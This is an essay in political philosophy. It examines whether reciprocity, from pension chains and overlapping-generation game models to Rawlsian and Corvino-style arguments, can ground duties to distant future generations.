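Under ascending reciprocity, the parents claim what they gave their own parents, so each of 50 children must pay three times as much as each of 150 would. Under double reciprocity, each child repays the 5 units spent on her, however many siblings she has, so in old age the parents can claim 7.5 units each if there are 150 children but only 2.5 if there are 50. In Gosseries's terms, double reciprocity is demo-sensitive, unlike either form of indirect reciprocity.

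This seems fair to the children, since nobody has to return more than she received for her own upbringing. But a generation that wanted children and could not have them would face a poor old age, even though it had fully supported its own parents. It is also unclear who within the generation should get the 750 units. A childless woman who paid school taxes for forty years also helped to raise the children, though less than a mother of four did.

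Taken seriously, the model might require much larger pensions than people now get. Professor Bichot, a contributor to a French-language collection on fairness between generations, used it to criticise the indirect model. Schwarzberg (2010) reports in *Générations Equitables*, a review of the collection, that Bichot estimated that spending on children exceeds what pensioners will get back from them, perhaps by a factor of four. Schwarzberg thinks Bichot left out some expenses by counting only education, family benefits and the direct cost of raising a child. Including them would raise the factor further. But few people believe that a parent who spends lavishly on a child is therefore owed an equally lavish pension.

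Sá Valente still defends double reciprocity because he wants pensions to be stable without being unequal. Ascending reciprocity makes them stable but lets a rich generation draw on a poorer one. If children instead owed support only to parents worse off than themselves, payments would rise and fall with each generation's fortunes, and people could not plan for old age.

*The Political Economy of Intergenerational Cooperation* (2005) studies families in which self-enforcing "constitutions" govern both how many children people have and what the generations give one another. It concludes that good public policy would include a child benefit as well as a pension. Together, the two payments are close to double reciprocity run by a state, because people receive money when they are too young to work and again when they are too old.

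Double reciprocity doesn't by itself create obligations to people far in the future. Once the child born in 2050 has supported the woman in retirement, neither owes the other anything. The woman owes nothing to people born in 2100, who will themselves be indebted to whoever raises them.

### Gauthier and Heath on the chain

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier extends his theory to the unborn, whom it had seemed to exclude, by pointing out that generations overlap. Each person deals with both older and younger people. If she and her contemporaries agreed to use up everything they had, they would soon need the cooperation of younger people, who would have no reason to accept such terms. Those younger people must in turn reach terms with people younger than themselves. Gauthier concludes that direct cooperation between overlapping generations indirectly links people across the whole of history.

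The philosopher Joseph Heath came to the same question through an argument with some consequentialists. They thought they could refute Rawls by pointing out that society cannot be a system of cooperation if it extends over many generations, since later people can't reciprocate. Heath (2025) recalls in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* that he replied with a version of the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory. Roughly, these results show that self-interested players who meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds can sustain cooperation by making future treatment depend on past conduct. Heath's point was that the theorem also holds for overlapping generations, in which the person who repays you is not the person you helped.

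Heath first made this argument in 1997 and developed it in *The Structure of Intergenerational Cooperation* (2013), with pay-as-you-go pensions as his main example. A worker supports the retired because younger people will support her only if she does. Heath draws the strong conclusion that generations that never coexist can still cooperate. The woman aged 30 and someone born in 2100 would then belong to the same system, although neither will ever do anything for the other face to face.

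Heath found pensions a more complicated example than he had expected. He thinks that people who save privately for retirement still rely on the young, although the bookkeeping makes them seem to live off their own money. Nobody can store food or nursing care for thirty years, so a retired saver holds only a claim on goods and services that younger people must produce. Younger people could default on that claim, for instance by letting inflation destroy the currency. If Heath is right, almost everyone who hopes to retire depends on the chain, whatever kind of pension they have.

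Heath also separates three systems of cooperation inside an ordinary pension. The first, the retirement system, links generations. The second pools the risk of outliving one's savings, and the third pools the risk of retiring when investments are down. He considers the second and third essentially arrangements among people of about the same age. In the second, for example, people who die at 70 leave money in the pool for those in their cohort who live to 95. He criticises the title of Michael Otsuka's book *How to Pool Risk Across Generations* because, in his view, the cooperation between generations in a pension does not pool risk at all. So Heath's best example of a chain shows people of different generations exchanging goods over time, but not agreeing to bear risks for one another.

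### A two-period model

A small model illustrates the conditions for this cooperation. Everyone lives for two periods, young and old. In each period one cohort is young and the previous one is old, and to begin with all cohorts are the same size. A young person can give one unit of goods to support an old person. The unit is worth 1 to the young person, who can work for more, and 2 to the old person, who can't. The rule is that each cohort gives when young, and a cohort that did not give receives nothing when old.

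Let p be the probability that the next cohort complies. Someone who pays loses 1 for certain and gains 2 with probability p:

expected gain from paying = 2p − 1

Someone who doesn't pay gets 0, so paying is worthwhile only if 2p − 1 > 0, meaning the next cohort is more likely than not to comply. At p = 0.6 a selfish person expects to gain 0.2 by paying, and at p = 0.4 she expects to lose 0.2.

She needs no affection for the old or gratitude towards anyone. But p depends on what the next cohort expects of the cohort after it, and so on, so she cannot simply look it up. Everyone has a reason to pay if they all believe that the young will always pay, and nobody has a reason to if they all believe that the young will stop. Both patterns are stable, so the model explains how selfish people could keep a chain going, but it does not show that they will.

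The rule must also distinguish justified refusals to pay from unjustified ones. Call four successive cohorts A, B, C and D, and suppose that A paid but B refuses to support A. C should then refuse to support B, and D should still support C because C's refusal was justified. If D looks only at whether C paid, D will refuse too, and one failure will end the scheme for good. Lukyanov and Li, in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, build this distinction into a related model with two populations, whose members also live for two periods. Some of their players are honest types, who cooperate with everyone except a person known to have defected against a cooperating partner. Such a defection leaves a stigma that lasts into old age, but refusing to help a defector does not.

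### When the next cohort shrinks

Now let 80 young people follow 100 old ones. Either the contribution stays the same or the pension does.

If each young person still gives one unit, the 100 old people share 80 units. Each gets 0.8 of a unit, which is worth 1.6 to her. She gave 1 unit when she was young, so if she had foreseen the fall in births, she would have needed p to be above 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.625.

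If each old person still gets a whole unit, the 80 young people must pay 1.25 each. They can expect a pension worth 2 if the next cohort complies, so they need p to be above 1.25 ÷ 2 = 0.625, the same threshold as in the first case. The older cohort bears the loss in the first case, and the younger cohort bears it in this one.

With 50 young people, the margin disappears. If the contribution is fixed, each old person gets a benefit worth 1, exactly what she paid, even if everyone complies. If the pension is fixed, each young person pays 2 to receive 2. With fewer than 50, a young person loses by joining the scheme even if she is certain of being paid. More generally, if the next cohort is n times as large as the one it supports, p must exceed 1/(2n) for joining to be worthwhile.

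Europe's cohorts are shrinking enough to matter, though not by half. Population Europe cites a European Commission projection that by 2038 people over 65 will outnumber those aged 20 to 40. People between 40 and 65 also pay contributions, so the burden on each worker will rise less than that comparison suggests. Growth can also make up for a falling number of workers, because workers who produce more can support more pensioners with the same share of their pay.

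*Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups* (Bognár 2024) focuses on this kind of fragility. Bognár starts with a simple model of cooperation through indirect reciprocity and shows how shocks from outside the scheme, such as demographic change, can make cooperation break down. He then argues that a principle for sharing things fairly between the young and the old must take account of whether cooperation would survive if the principle were applied. He applies this argument to a dispute between distributive egalitarians, who care about how much each person gets, and relational egalitarians, who care about whether people can live together as equals.

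The two-period model helps explain why stability should matter to both. A parliament might decide that equality requires each old person to have two units instead of one. With equal cohorts, every young person would pay 2. If the second unit is worth only as much to an old person as it costs a young one, the whole pension is worth 3, and p must now exceed two-thirds. Young people who put the chance at 0.6 would pay for the smaller pension but not the larger one, so the old may end up with nothing. A believer in reciprocity can't dismiss this as merely practical, because the theory bases the duty on an exchange that has to continue.

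### The last generation

If a cohort knows that nobody will come after it, p is zero and selfish people in it will not support the old. The cohort before it knows that it will get no support, so it won't support the old either, and neither will the one before that. If everyone knew from the beginning that there would be exactly fifty cohorts, purely selfish people would never start supporting the old.

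Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It also threatens indirect reciprocity in the biologists' sense, where people help those with a good reputation. *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation* (2013) shows that an evolutionary version of backward induction can destroy this cooperation, but only if some players count the rounds and then stop cooperating.

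People rarely know where they stand in the sequence, and an uncertain end undermines cooperation much less than a known one. Suppose each cohort sees a 10 per cent chance that some catastrophe, such as one caused by AI, will leave it without successors. If successors who do exist comply with probability c, then p = 0.9c, and contributing is worthwhile as long as c is above about 0.56. Even with a 40 per cent chance of having no successors, joining is still worthwhile if any successors are nearly certain to contribute, but above 50 per cent it isn't worthwhile even if they are certain to.

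A theory of obligation gives a different answer here from a theory of self-interest. Under ascending reciprocity, the last generation still owes its parents a pension because they supported their own parents, even though no one will support the last generation in turn. Sá Valente considers this a more serious problem than the first generation's windfall. He doesn't think a bad bargain is always unjust, since nobody could complain of unequal treatment if every generation lost to the same extent. But he allows that a generation might have a complaint if it alone lost while all the others broke even. Under double reciprocity, the last generation's duty is easier to defend, because its members owe a debt to the people who paid to raise them, whether or not anyone pays them later.

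### Harms that arrive after the overlap

So far the cohorts have passed only benefits along the chain. To test whether the same incentives could keep people from leaving risks behind, suppose that A has a cheap way of making power that is worth an extra 0.3 to each of its members. The waste is harmless until D is old and A, B and C are dead, when each member of D will lose 10.

If the waste leaked while A was old, B could withhold A's support, and a selfish member of A would take that into account. The delay removes this deterrent. B is unharmed, and under the original rule it supports A because A contributed. Each member of A ends up with −1 + 2 + 0.3 = 1.3 instead of 1, and D is worse off by 10 even though the chain of support is unbroken.

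This is the collective action problem that Gardiner described. He calls its purest version, in which generations never overlap, the pure intergenerational problem. Heath can fairly object that real generations overlap, but a harm delayed long enough affects no one who could retaliate, so for that harm it is as if the generations had never overlapped. Gustaf Arrhenius argued in 1999 that people beyond the overlap fall outside a theory of justice based on mutual advantage.

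The same thing can happen gradually. Gosseries points out that every generation might rationally follow a rule that slowly shrinks the inheritance. For instance, each cohort could pay its pensions in full and use up a tenth of the natural resources it inherited. A stock of 1,000 units would fall to 900, then 810, and after ten generations to about 350, without anyone breaking the rule. In 2008, Gosseries reviewed the debate between Heath and Arrhenius and thought it was inconclusive.

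Heath's folk theorem suggests a reply, because it allows cooperation to depend on much richer rules than "support those who paid". The cohorts could agree to support the old only if the old paid, left no delayed harm, and refused support to any cohort that had left one. B would then refuse to support A. If B supported A anyway, C would refuse to support B. Refusing saves B a unit and protects its own pension, so B has a selfish reason to enforce the rule. D, who would be the victim, doesn't have to do anything, because the threat to A comes from B, a cohort that A does meet.

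The reply partly works. A's best way to break the new rule is to build the power stations and not support the old, which gives each member 0.3. Obeying the rule gives each member 2p − 1, so A obeys if p is above 0.65. This condition is stricter than the previous one, but perhaps achievable.

For a general gain of g, A obeys only if p exceeds (1 + g)/2. If the power were worth 1 or more to each member of A, losing the pension could not deter A even if the next cohort were certain to comply. The formula does not include the harm to D, so A is equally easy to deter from taking a small profit whether doing so would kill thousands of people or waste an afternoon of their time, and if the profit is large, the chain cannot deter A in either case.

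If D bargains instead, as in Gauthier's approach, the people who caused the harm to D bear only a limited part of it, because the most any cohort can take away from its elders is the support it gives them. When D is young, it could refuse to support C unless C cleans up the waste. C, expecting this, could put pressure on B, and B on A. But C would rather lose a pension worth 2 than spend 10 on the clean-up.

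The richer rule also requires B to know about the danger, and nobody notices the most troubling delayed harms in time. Even with full knowledge, selfish people seem to have little reason to choose this rule. If A, B and C can each gain 0.3 by leaving a harm to someone further down the line, all three do better under a rule that checks only whether people paid. The folk theorem shows that either rule could be stable once people expect it. Choosing the rule that protects D requires some concern for D, which the appeal to self-interest was meant to make unnecessary.

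### The same people at different ages

According to Gentile and Sacconi, Gosseries argues in a 2026 article that what people often call reciprocity between age groups is better understood as reciprocity between individuals over the course of their lives. Because the young become old, the groups that seem to exchange benefits contain the same people at different stages of life.

A comparison between age groups can miss unfairness between cohorts. In the two-period model, suppose every old person receives a pension of one unit while cohorts shrink from 100 to 80 and then stay at 80. Members of the first cohort of 80 pay 1.25 each, but those born later pay only 1. Sá Valente and Gosseries note that governments and researchers prefer comparisons between age groups because these need data from only one point in time, whereas comparing cohorts requires following people throughout their lives and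 predicting the years they have not yet lived.

Gosseries therefore proposes to apply reciprocity to cohorts over time instead of to age groups, so that it can account for population changes. He thinks reciprocity-based theories have tended to assume a steady population, as Rawls did. Elisabetta Galeotti, writing in the same collection, thinks unstable populations make this kind of balancing unworkable even between cohorts. She would guarantee everyone enough for their stage of life and be particularly generous to the young, because deprivation in childhood can leave people worse off for decades.

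His argument also helps explain why pensions seemed such a promising model for duties to the distant future. A worker who supports the old belongs to an arrangement that will later support her. It appeals mainly because she will be old herself one day, but she will never be one of the people living above a waste store in 2500.

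## Arguments that future people already stand in reciprocal relations with us

Defenders of chain reciprocity accept that nobody born in 2500 can do anything for someone alive in 2026, so they rely on the generations in between to connect the two. The philosopher Fausto Corvino disagreed in 2023, arguing that people not yet born already benefit the living and can therefore stand in a direct exchange with them. Anja Karnein, Christie Hartley and Matthias Fritsch instead redefine reciprocity so that it can hold between people who never trade anything with each other.

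### Customers who do not exist yet

Corvino distrusts chains of reciprocity because they work only in favourable conditions. A grandmother can protect her granddaughter by threatening to disinherit a daughter who is squandering the family's money. Once she has handed the money over, or died, she can no longer make that threat. Corvino wants a reason that would motivate even selfish people and doesn't depend on the grandmother staying alive.

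Corvino finds reciprocity with future people in the way modern economies work. A drug company pays for research because it expects to sell medicines for decades, some of them to people who do not exist yet. Corvino cites a McKinsey estimate that research and development cost about $2.9 trillion in 2019. Investors who bought Amazon shares in 1997 were betting partly on customers not yet born, and governments borrow expecting later taxpayers to take over the debt.

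Corvino's most detailed example is the Channel Tunnel, which cost £9.5 billion and employed more than 15,000 workers between 1988 and 1994. Borrowing covered 80 per cent of the cost. The company behind it was founded in 1986 but paid its first dividend only in 2009, and its concession, originally for 55 years, now runs for 99. Investors accepted those terms because they expected the tunnel to have passengers for generations. In his view, passengers not yet born helped to pay the workers' wages in advance.

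Corvino calls projects like this transgenerational actions, a term he takes from Tiziana Andina, who is herself sceptical that reciprocity can support duties to future people. He argues in Gauthier's style. The living can make the unborn better or worse off, and they gain now from a reasonable expectation that the unborn will exist and be able to carry on today's projects. Both sides benefit, so there is a cooperative surplus, and it is rational for the living to leave their successors well enough off to keep that expectation reasonable. Corvino calls this level of welfare transgenerational sufficiency and holds that justice as reciprocity requires each generation to secure it for those who follow.

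What counts as sufficient depends on how far ahead a society's projects reach. Corvino thinks the level was lower in the ancient world, where most private business had a short horizon, and will probably keep rising. He does not require equality between generations, because people somewhat poorer than their ancestors could still run a tunnel. The duty holds only as long as the burden of meeting it is no greater than what the living gain from the expectation.

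To include people whom the living will never meet, Corvino imagines astronomers discovering that the sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, nobody could borrow long-term, and people who could not get new credit would have little reason to repay old debts. Someone deciding in 2040 whether to buy a long-dated bond could foresee this and would probably spend the money instead. So the loss of everyone who would have been born in the twenty-second century would hurt people who expected to die well before it began. A pension scheme with a known last generation collapses through the same backward induction.

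### A world without children

Corvino's other model concerns meaning instead of money, and comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines that everyone has become infertile, though nobody dies early. He expects people would lose interest in work such as cancer research, which may take longer than a lifetime to succeed, and in writing books for readers they will never meet. They would see less point in keeping up the customs of a club or a nation. Even games and music might give them less pleasure.

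If Scheffler is right, the living need future people in order to value much of what they do. He later described this as a form of mutual dependence that gives us reasons of "evaluative reciprocity" to take future people's interests seriously. But he mainly wants to show that people care about humanity's future for its own sake, and he doesn't present that concern as part of an exchange.

Corvino accepts that future people give meaning to present activities, but doubts that this is enough to support a general duty to them. In his version of the story, aliens secretly release a virus that will make everyone infertile, and tell only one person, a cancer researcher. Her work can no longer benefit the patients she had in mind, but Corvino thinks she might well carry on for her salary, her reputation and the pleasure of solving hard problems. If the news got out, her funders would expect no return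 and withdraw their money, and she would then stop. He concludes that we need future people more for economic reasons than for the meaning they give to our work.

He supports this with research suggesting that pay, interesting work and status usually matter more to people in their jobs than a worthy cause. But that research can't settle the matter, because the people in it took for granted that the world would continue. Someone who ranks purpose below pay in those circumstances may still be unable to work without any purpose at all.

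### Whether an expectation is a contribution

*On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity* (Wiseman 2025), a reply to Corvino in *Economics and Philosophy*, challenges the step from benefit to reciprocity. Corvino hopes to satisfy both Gauthier's kind of theory, based on self-interested reciprocity, and Rawls's kind, based on fair reciprocity, in which the parties choose terms from a position of equality. Wiseman argues that the relation Corvino describes is not the one that either theory requires, and that neither theory would endorse transgenerational sufficiency in a contract between generations. He extends the objection to every account on which unborn people directly benefit the living in the present, which would include one built on Scheffler's idea.

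Corvino's own story about the aliens gives some support to the first of these conclusions. While only the researcher knows about the virus, banks lend and companies invest as usual. The living get the full economic benefit that Corvino credits to future people, although there will be no future people. The benefit comes from living people's belief that there will be future people, whether or not that belief is true.

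Corvino could answer that the expectation must be reasonable, and that it won't stay so for long if the living ruin the world their successors will need. That gives the living an interest in how their successors fare. But people have an interest in many things that do nothing in return for them. A farmer plans his year around the rain but owes it nothing. Future people, unlike rain, can be wronged, but a reciprocity theory is supposed to base what we owe them on what they contribute.

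In some of Corvino's examples, the later person does contribute something. A passenger born in 1995 who buys a tunnel ticket in 2020 helps to repay investors who are still alive. However, her life overlaps with theirs, and her case is much like that of the child who will one day support the woman in retirement. A passenger in 2080 will mostly be paying that year's shareholders.

Future people would also contribute something if their actions could benefit the dead. Corvino describes a director of commercial films who longs for the critics' respect but dies without it. Later critics judge her work to be great. If a life can go better because of what happens after it ends, those critics have benefited her. Corvino does not rely on this idea, because many people think that welfare depends on experience, and because most people care only a little about what happens after they die. The idea would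 also support a rather selective duty, since the director would have a reason to care about future film critics but hardly any to care about a farmer living above a waste store.

Another difficulty is that, unlike Gauthier's two producers, the unborn cannot refuse a bad offer. Corvino admits this, and also that the living can discover only afterwards whether they left enough. If they left too little, their successors will be less able to continue their projects, but nobody will have withdrawn cooperation in protest. Rawls's equal parties also seem unlikely to accept Corvino's standard, which bases the minimum on what keeps earlier generations' investments sound. Someone who did not know which generation she belonged to would want a minimum based on what she needs to live well.

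Much therefore depends on how badly a given harm would damage those investments. Corvino compares limiting global warming to 1.5°C with letting it reach 2°C. He cites projections that output per person in 2100 would be 5 per cent lower at 2°C, and as much as 10 to 20 per cent lower in many tropical and subtropical countries. He thinks all long-term investment would become riskier because nobody could tell which projects later people would have to abandon, so even selfish people should prefer the stricter limit.

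This may underrate investors' tolerance for uncertainty. In an economy that grows by 1.5 per cent a year, a 5 per cent loss is about three and a half years' growth. Lenders would probably still finance a railway whose passengers in 2100 would be only as rich as they would otherwise have been in 2096. Corvino has a stronger case for countries facing larger losses, but if those countries attract little long-term investment, people alive today have less to lose by letting them fall behind.

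The economic incentive almost disappears for a harm five centuries away. An investor in 2026 who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year would value a loss of £1 million in 2500 at about 82 pence. The story about the exploding sun doesn't help much, because it depends on everyone dying and knowing it in advance, whereas a leak that sickened one valley in 2500 would leave plenty of customers elsewhere.

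### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls described society as "a fair system of cooperation over time from one generation to the next" (quoted in Otsuka 2023), even though he saw that benefits flow only from earlier generations to later ones. His just savings principle is meant to specify what fairness requires when the beneficiaries cannot give anything back. It covers natural resources and the environment as well as money, because just institutions can last only if people pass on what those institutions need.

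Rawls derives his principles from the original position, an imagined choice by people who do not know their own class, talents or generation. He discussed two ways of taking future generations into account. The parties could be a general assembly of people from every generation, or they could all be contemporaries who do not know when they live. Rawls chose contemporaries because he thought that an assembly of everyone who ever will or could exist stretched the imagination too far. David Heyd, who rejects reciprocity as a basis for duties to later generations, examines both options in *A Value or an Obligation?*.

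If the parties are contemporaries who care only about themselves, they have no reason to save anything. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and no decision now can change that. If the parties saved, they would give something up and all the benefit would go to other people.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, much as heads of families do. Barry objected that a principle of justice could not plausibly depend on parental feeling. In this version, duties to future people rest entirely on affection, and most people's affection weakens around their great-grandchildren, so it could hardly support a strong duty to someone born in 2500.

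Rawls later dropped the assumption. In *Political Liberalism* he asks the parties to choose a savings principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed. Suppose they don't know whether their generation has 100 units of wealth or 1,000. If every generation saved nothing, all might stay as poor as the earliest, but if every generation saved half, those with 100 units would have to live on 50. The parties would probably choose a rate in between, and might ask less of poor generations than of rich ones.

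In this version, the parties have to save because they cannot fairly exempt themselves from a rule they would want others to have followed. Nobody returns a benefit to the people who provided it. One could call this hypothetical reciprocity, since each generation treats its successors as it would have wanted its predecessors to treat it. It resembles descending reciprocity, except that the reason for saving is not what earlier generations actually handed down. This suggests that a generation whose parents wasted everything would still have a duty to save, though Rawls worked out his principle assuming that everyone complies.

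In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen considers two unsolved problems for a theory of this kind. The first is explaining why the parties would want to save, and how much. The second is that the rate of saving can affect how many people will exist, and which ones.

Rawls's later method could also apply to danger. People who might turn out to live in 2500 would not want their predecessors to have buried waste carelessly, or to have been so cautious that they never built a power station. The method is the right way to think about risk because the parties must consider a danger from the position of those who will inherit it, but the result depends on how cautious the parties are.

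### Two meanings of reciprocity

Rawls placed reciprocity between impartiality, which aims at the common good, and mutual advantage, which requires everyone to gain compared with where they started. Gentile and Sacconi find two ideas of reciprocity in his work. Comparative reciprocity concerns how people distribute the benefits and burdens of cooperation, and is closely tied to actual exchange. Noncomparative reciprocity is mutual respect between free and equal citizens, and doesn't involve balancing what each gives and gets.

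A severely disabled citizen may cost the public more than she will ever pay in taxes, so she gives less than she receives by the comparative standard. Her tax record is irrelevant under the noncomparative standard, which holds that she and her fellow citizens owe each other an equal vote and equal respect. Readers who found it harsh that Gauthier gives her no bargaining power will probably prefer this idea. But a philosopher who applies it to people born in 2500 has to explain how people who never meet can respect each other.

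#### Karnein's shared project

Karnein (2015) argued that a concern with the long-term effects of climate change requires a theory of justice between generations that never overlap, and that philosophers lacked a robust one based on duties. In 2022, she interpreted Rawls as allowing people to cooperate across time. As Gentile and Sacconi describe her reading, members of a society take part in one long project, and earlier and later generations both contribute to its shared goals.

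A large dictionary is an example of such a project. Suppose it takes eighty years, and the first editors die having reached the letter F. Their successors inherit several finished volumes and many notes. By completing the dictionary, they give the first editors the result they were working for. Each group gives the other something, so Karnein's account keeps more of the ordinary idea of exchange than the other two do.

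It is less clear whether the first editors gain anything. If they do, events after their deaths must be able to matter to them, which Corvino tried to avoid assuming. Karnein might reply that contributing to a common goal is enough, even if nobody's life goes better. But then the later editors have to share the goal. They might think the dictionary a waste of time, and they could not have been consulted before they were born.

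People in any century have reason to want just institutions, so these are a better candidate for a shared goal than a dictionary. But a duty to protect a shared project does not always protect the people in it. Someone who thought only about the shared goal would have reason to prevent a danger that would destroy a country's courts and parliament, but might accept one that would kill forty people in one valley in 2500, because the institutions would survive.

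#### Hartley's respect for fellow citizens

Hartley's 2026 argument better supports duties to the people in the valley. She accepts that generations that never overlap cannot literally work together. But according to Gentile and Sacconi, she bases duties to the future on the reciprocity that living citizens owe one another.

In Hartley's view, citizens of a liberal democracy share the project of creating and sustaining a community of mutual respect. They recognise that each of them has what Rawls called an inviolability founded on justice, meaning roughly that nobody may sacrifice one person's basic claims for the greater advantage of others. They also expect people not yet born to inherit the project, and recognise that those people will be inviolable too. Because the actions of the living affect whether their successors can carry the project on, the living must consider those effects to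 stay faithful to a commitment they have made to one another.

This argument relies on two claims about respect, that living people owe it to one another and that they acknowledge future people will be entitled to it. To see which matters more, suppose every living citizen agrees to store dangerous waste in thin steel drums because it is cheap. None of them has let the others down. The decision is surely still wrong, and the obvious explanation is that it disregards the people who will live near the drums.

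Hartley could reply that citizens cannot release one another from this commitment, because a community that disregards some people's inviolability is no longer the one they set out to build. That reply is fair, but it works only because the project already includes respect for everyone who will inherit it. Citizens who had promised to respect only one another could keep that promise and still leave the drums to rust.

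It is also unclear who will inherit the project. The drums might leak into a river that flows into another country, whose citizens will never belong to this community. In *Contractualism and Future Generations*, Arrhenius and Andersson see a similar difficulty in democratic theory's boundary problem, the question of who should be included in the people. If all persons are inviolable, so are the foreigners downstream, but then their protection doesn't come from membership in a shared project.

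#### Fritsch's asymmetrical reciprocity

Fritsch's *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* starts from descending reciprocity, in which each generation owes a debt because it depends on earlier ones. Fritsch adds that because the return goes to a third party, descending reciprocity leaves room for concern about that party's welfare, which reciprocity as mutual advantage does not. The relation is asymmetrical because the living have a responsibility for the next generation that the next generation does not have for them.

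The addition helps with Barry's toffee apple example, because a man who cares about the second stranger has a better reason to buy him one. But the debt may then be unnecessary, since a mother whose own parents neglected her still owes care to a child who depends on her. Having received good care might make a mother more willing to give it, or leave her with less excuse for failing to, and perhaps the debt contributes no more than this.

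Fritsch, in *Responses to Critics of Taking Turns with the Earth*, also defends a second proposal from his 2018 book, that generations should take turns. Turn-taking suits things people cannot divide, such as a river or the climate. If two children share a bicycle, the one who rides first should not hand it over with a bent wheel. That duty comes from their equal claim to the bicycle, so it would hold even if the second child had never done the first a favour. Turn-taking also fits risk better than a rule about the size of an inheritance, because a rider who loosens the brakes has wronged the next one even if she leaves her a gift.

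### Whether this is still reciprocity

One way to test these theories is to remove future people's side of the relation and see whether the duty survives. If nobody will ever complete or continue the work, Karnein's shared project fails, so reciprocity explains something in her account. Hartley's duty survives because it does not require future people to return the respect they receive. The mother's duty in Fritsch's case comes largely from a child's need for her, and the rider's from another child's equal claim. These duties might be very strong, but they rest on equal respect or on responsibility for people in one's power rather than on reciprocity.

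Defenders of the noncomparative view can object that this test assumes the comparative view, because it treats reciprocity as something that needs a response. The objection has some merit for contemporaries, since citizens who respect one another as equals stand in a two-way relation even if they never compare contributions, and each can hold the others to it. Someone born in 2500 might respect people alive today, for example by judging them fairly after their deaths, but they will not feel the effects, and their duty to her does not depend on whether she will respect them.

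The choice of name could still matter for motivation. Rawls thought that people tend to reciprocate from childhood, and he preferred reciprocity as a basis for justice partly because it requires less of them than general sympathy or exceptional virtue. Komter (2014), in *Idealized versus Real-Life Reciprocity*, compares Rawls's concept, which she calls idealized, with the one social scientists use to study practices such as gift exchange. A neighbour who returns a borrowed ladder with a jar of jam is responding to someone who helped him and may help him again. We have no such encouragement to respect people in 2500, so a theory that relies on that respect cannot assume that the habit of returning favours will make people comply.

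## The case against basing duties to future people on reciprocity

Other philosophers argue that contribution is the wrong basis for justice even among people alive at the same time. On their view, it doesn't matter much whether future people could give anything in return, or whether a chain of giving can reach people in the year 2500.

### The test from disability

Gosseries suggests first testing reciprocity on a contemporary. He imagines a person with multiple disabilities from birth, who will give society less than she receives, however much other people enjoy her company. He asks whether we owe her care because she or anyone else has given or will give us something, and whether what she gives should determine how much we owe her. He expects many people to answer no to both. If her care costs £40,000 a year and she earns £3,000, hardly anyone thinks that her fellow citizens owe her only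 £3,000 worth of care. Contribution therefore explains neither why we owe her something nor how much we owe.

Gosseries includes gifts from "someone else" because indirect reciprocity doesn't require the recipient to give anything. A defender could say that able adults owe care to someone who cannot reciprocate because other people cared for them as infants. But this doesn't explain why the adults should care for her rather than for a healthy child who would need much less. The obvious reason is that she needs the care, and she would need it whatever anyone had done for the adults.

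A follower of Gauthier can accept all this and still say that we should care for her out of kindness. Only people who think she could complain of injustice if the payments stopped will find the test persuasive, but that is probably most people. For them, being unable to contribute can't be enough to exclude someone from justice, which removes the main reason for excluding people in the remote future. This doesn't show that future people have claims, because they differ from her in other ways, notably in not existing yet.

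Allen Buchanan introduced the usual terms for this dispute in a 1990 article that contrasted justice as reciprocity with subject-centred justice. On the subject-centred view, people have claims because of what they are, for instance beings with needs and their own lives to lead, not because of what they can offer or threaten.

Buchanan also pointed out that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people have arranged things. A man who can't read may be a good farmhand in one economy and unemployable in another. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz, 2012) quotes Buchanan's worry that under justice as reciprocity we cannot even consider whether "the choice of criteria for membership in the class of contributors" is just. If employers and governments design work in a way that excludes the man, it seems unfair for them to say they owe him nothing because he doesn't work. But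 a theory based only on contributions gives us no grounds for criticising the design.

If a pension scheme links the generations in a chain, the living could break the chain by closing the scheme. On a strict reciprocity view, they would then have fewer duties to their successors, although their successors would need just as much from them as before.

### Reglitz on shared practices

In *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, Merten Reglitz (2016) extends this criticism to a much larger group of theories. He calls a theory practice-dependent if it holds that people owe one another distributive justice only as members of some shared practice, such as a state or a market. On a practice-independent theory, being a person with legitimate interests and a capacity for well-being is enough to be owed distributive justice. Reglitz assumes that we owe future people more than the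 conditions for a minimally decent life, and argues that no practice-dependent theory can explain why.

Reglitz begins with theories based on coercion. Thomas Nagel holds that a state may force its laws on people only if it treats them as equals in return, which includes distributing goods equally. But the laws of 2026 won't force anyone in 2500 to do anything, since people in 2500 can repeal them. Those people will have to live with the climate that the laws allowed, but Reglitz doesn't think that leaving people in a bad situation amounts to coercing them. Laura Valentini defines coercion more broadly, to include any system of rules that foreseeably and avoidably restricts people's freedom. Reglitz thinks this still focuses on the rules, when the problem is the state of the world that people acting under them leave behind.

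Under Miriam Ronzoni's theory of fair background conditions, people who make agreements should have adequate resources and a real chance to refuse. Future people can't refuse the world they are born into, and the living are deciding whether future generations will have adequate resources.

Under other theories, including those of Andrea Sangiovanni and Aaron James, people who contribute to a common practice are owed a fair return. Reglitz considers Heath's chain of overlapping generations one of the most promising ways to extend such theories to future people, but raises three objections to it.

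- **The chain is unstable.** It lasts only while it suits the people in it. A generation that was richer or less afraid of risk might prefer to save for itself, and could phase out the pension while guaranteeing its parents a minimum. Heath's theory would then give it no reason of justice to care about how well off other generations are.
- **The chain is incomplete.** The rules of a pension scheme don't settle how much its members may pollute the sea. Reglitz quotes Barry's remark that once people have property rights, justice as reciprocity can tell them how to trade fairly, but that it is silent about who should control natural resources in the first place. If there are several schemes, something also has to limit the damage that each may do to outsiders, and no scheme's own purposes supply that limit.
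- **The chain gives the wrong reasons.** Even if every future person happened to belong to some scheme, this would be a lucky accident. We can imagine people whom no scheme will ever reach, and it is hard to believe that they would be entitled to less for that reason.

The third objection is the most serious. Heath could answer the first two, at least in part, by describing a sturdier chain with more rules, but the third applies to any chain because it concerns what people would be entitled to without one.

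Reglitz concedes that Heath may have shown that some cooperation between generations exists, and that practices can affect the details of what our duties require. He doesn't try to settle whether future people should have equal shares, enough, or something else.

His argument depends heavily on its starting assumption. He defends this assumption by saying that most people believe it, and that the living know how much they affect the world their successors will get. A philosopher who thinks we owe the future only a decent minimum can therefore reject the argument at the outset.

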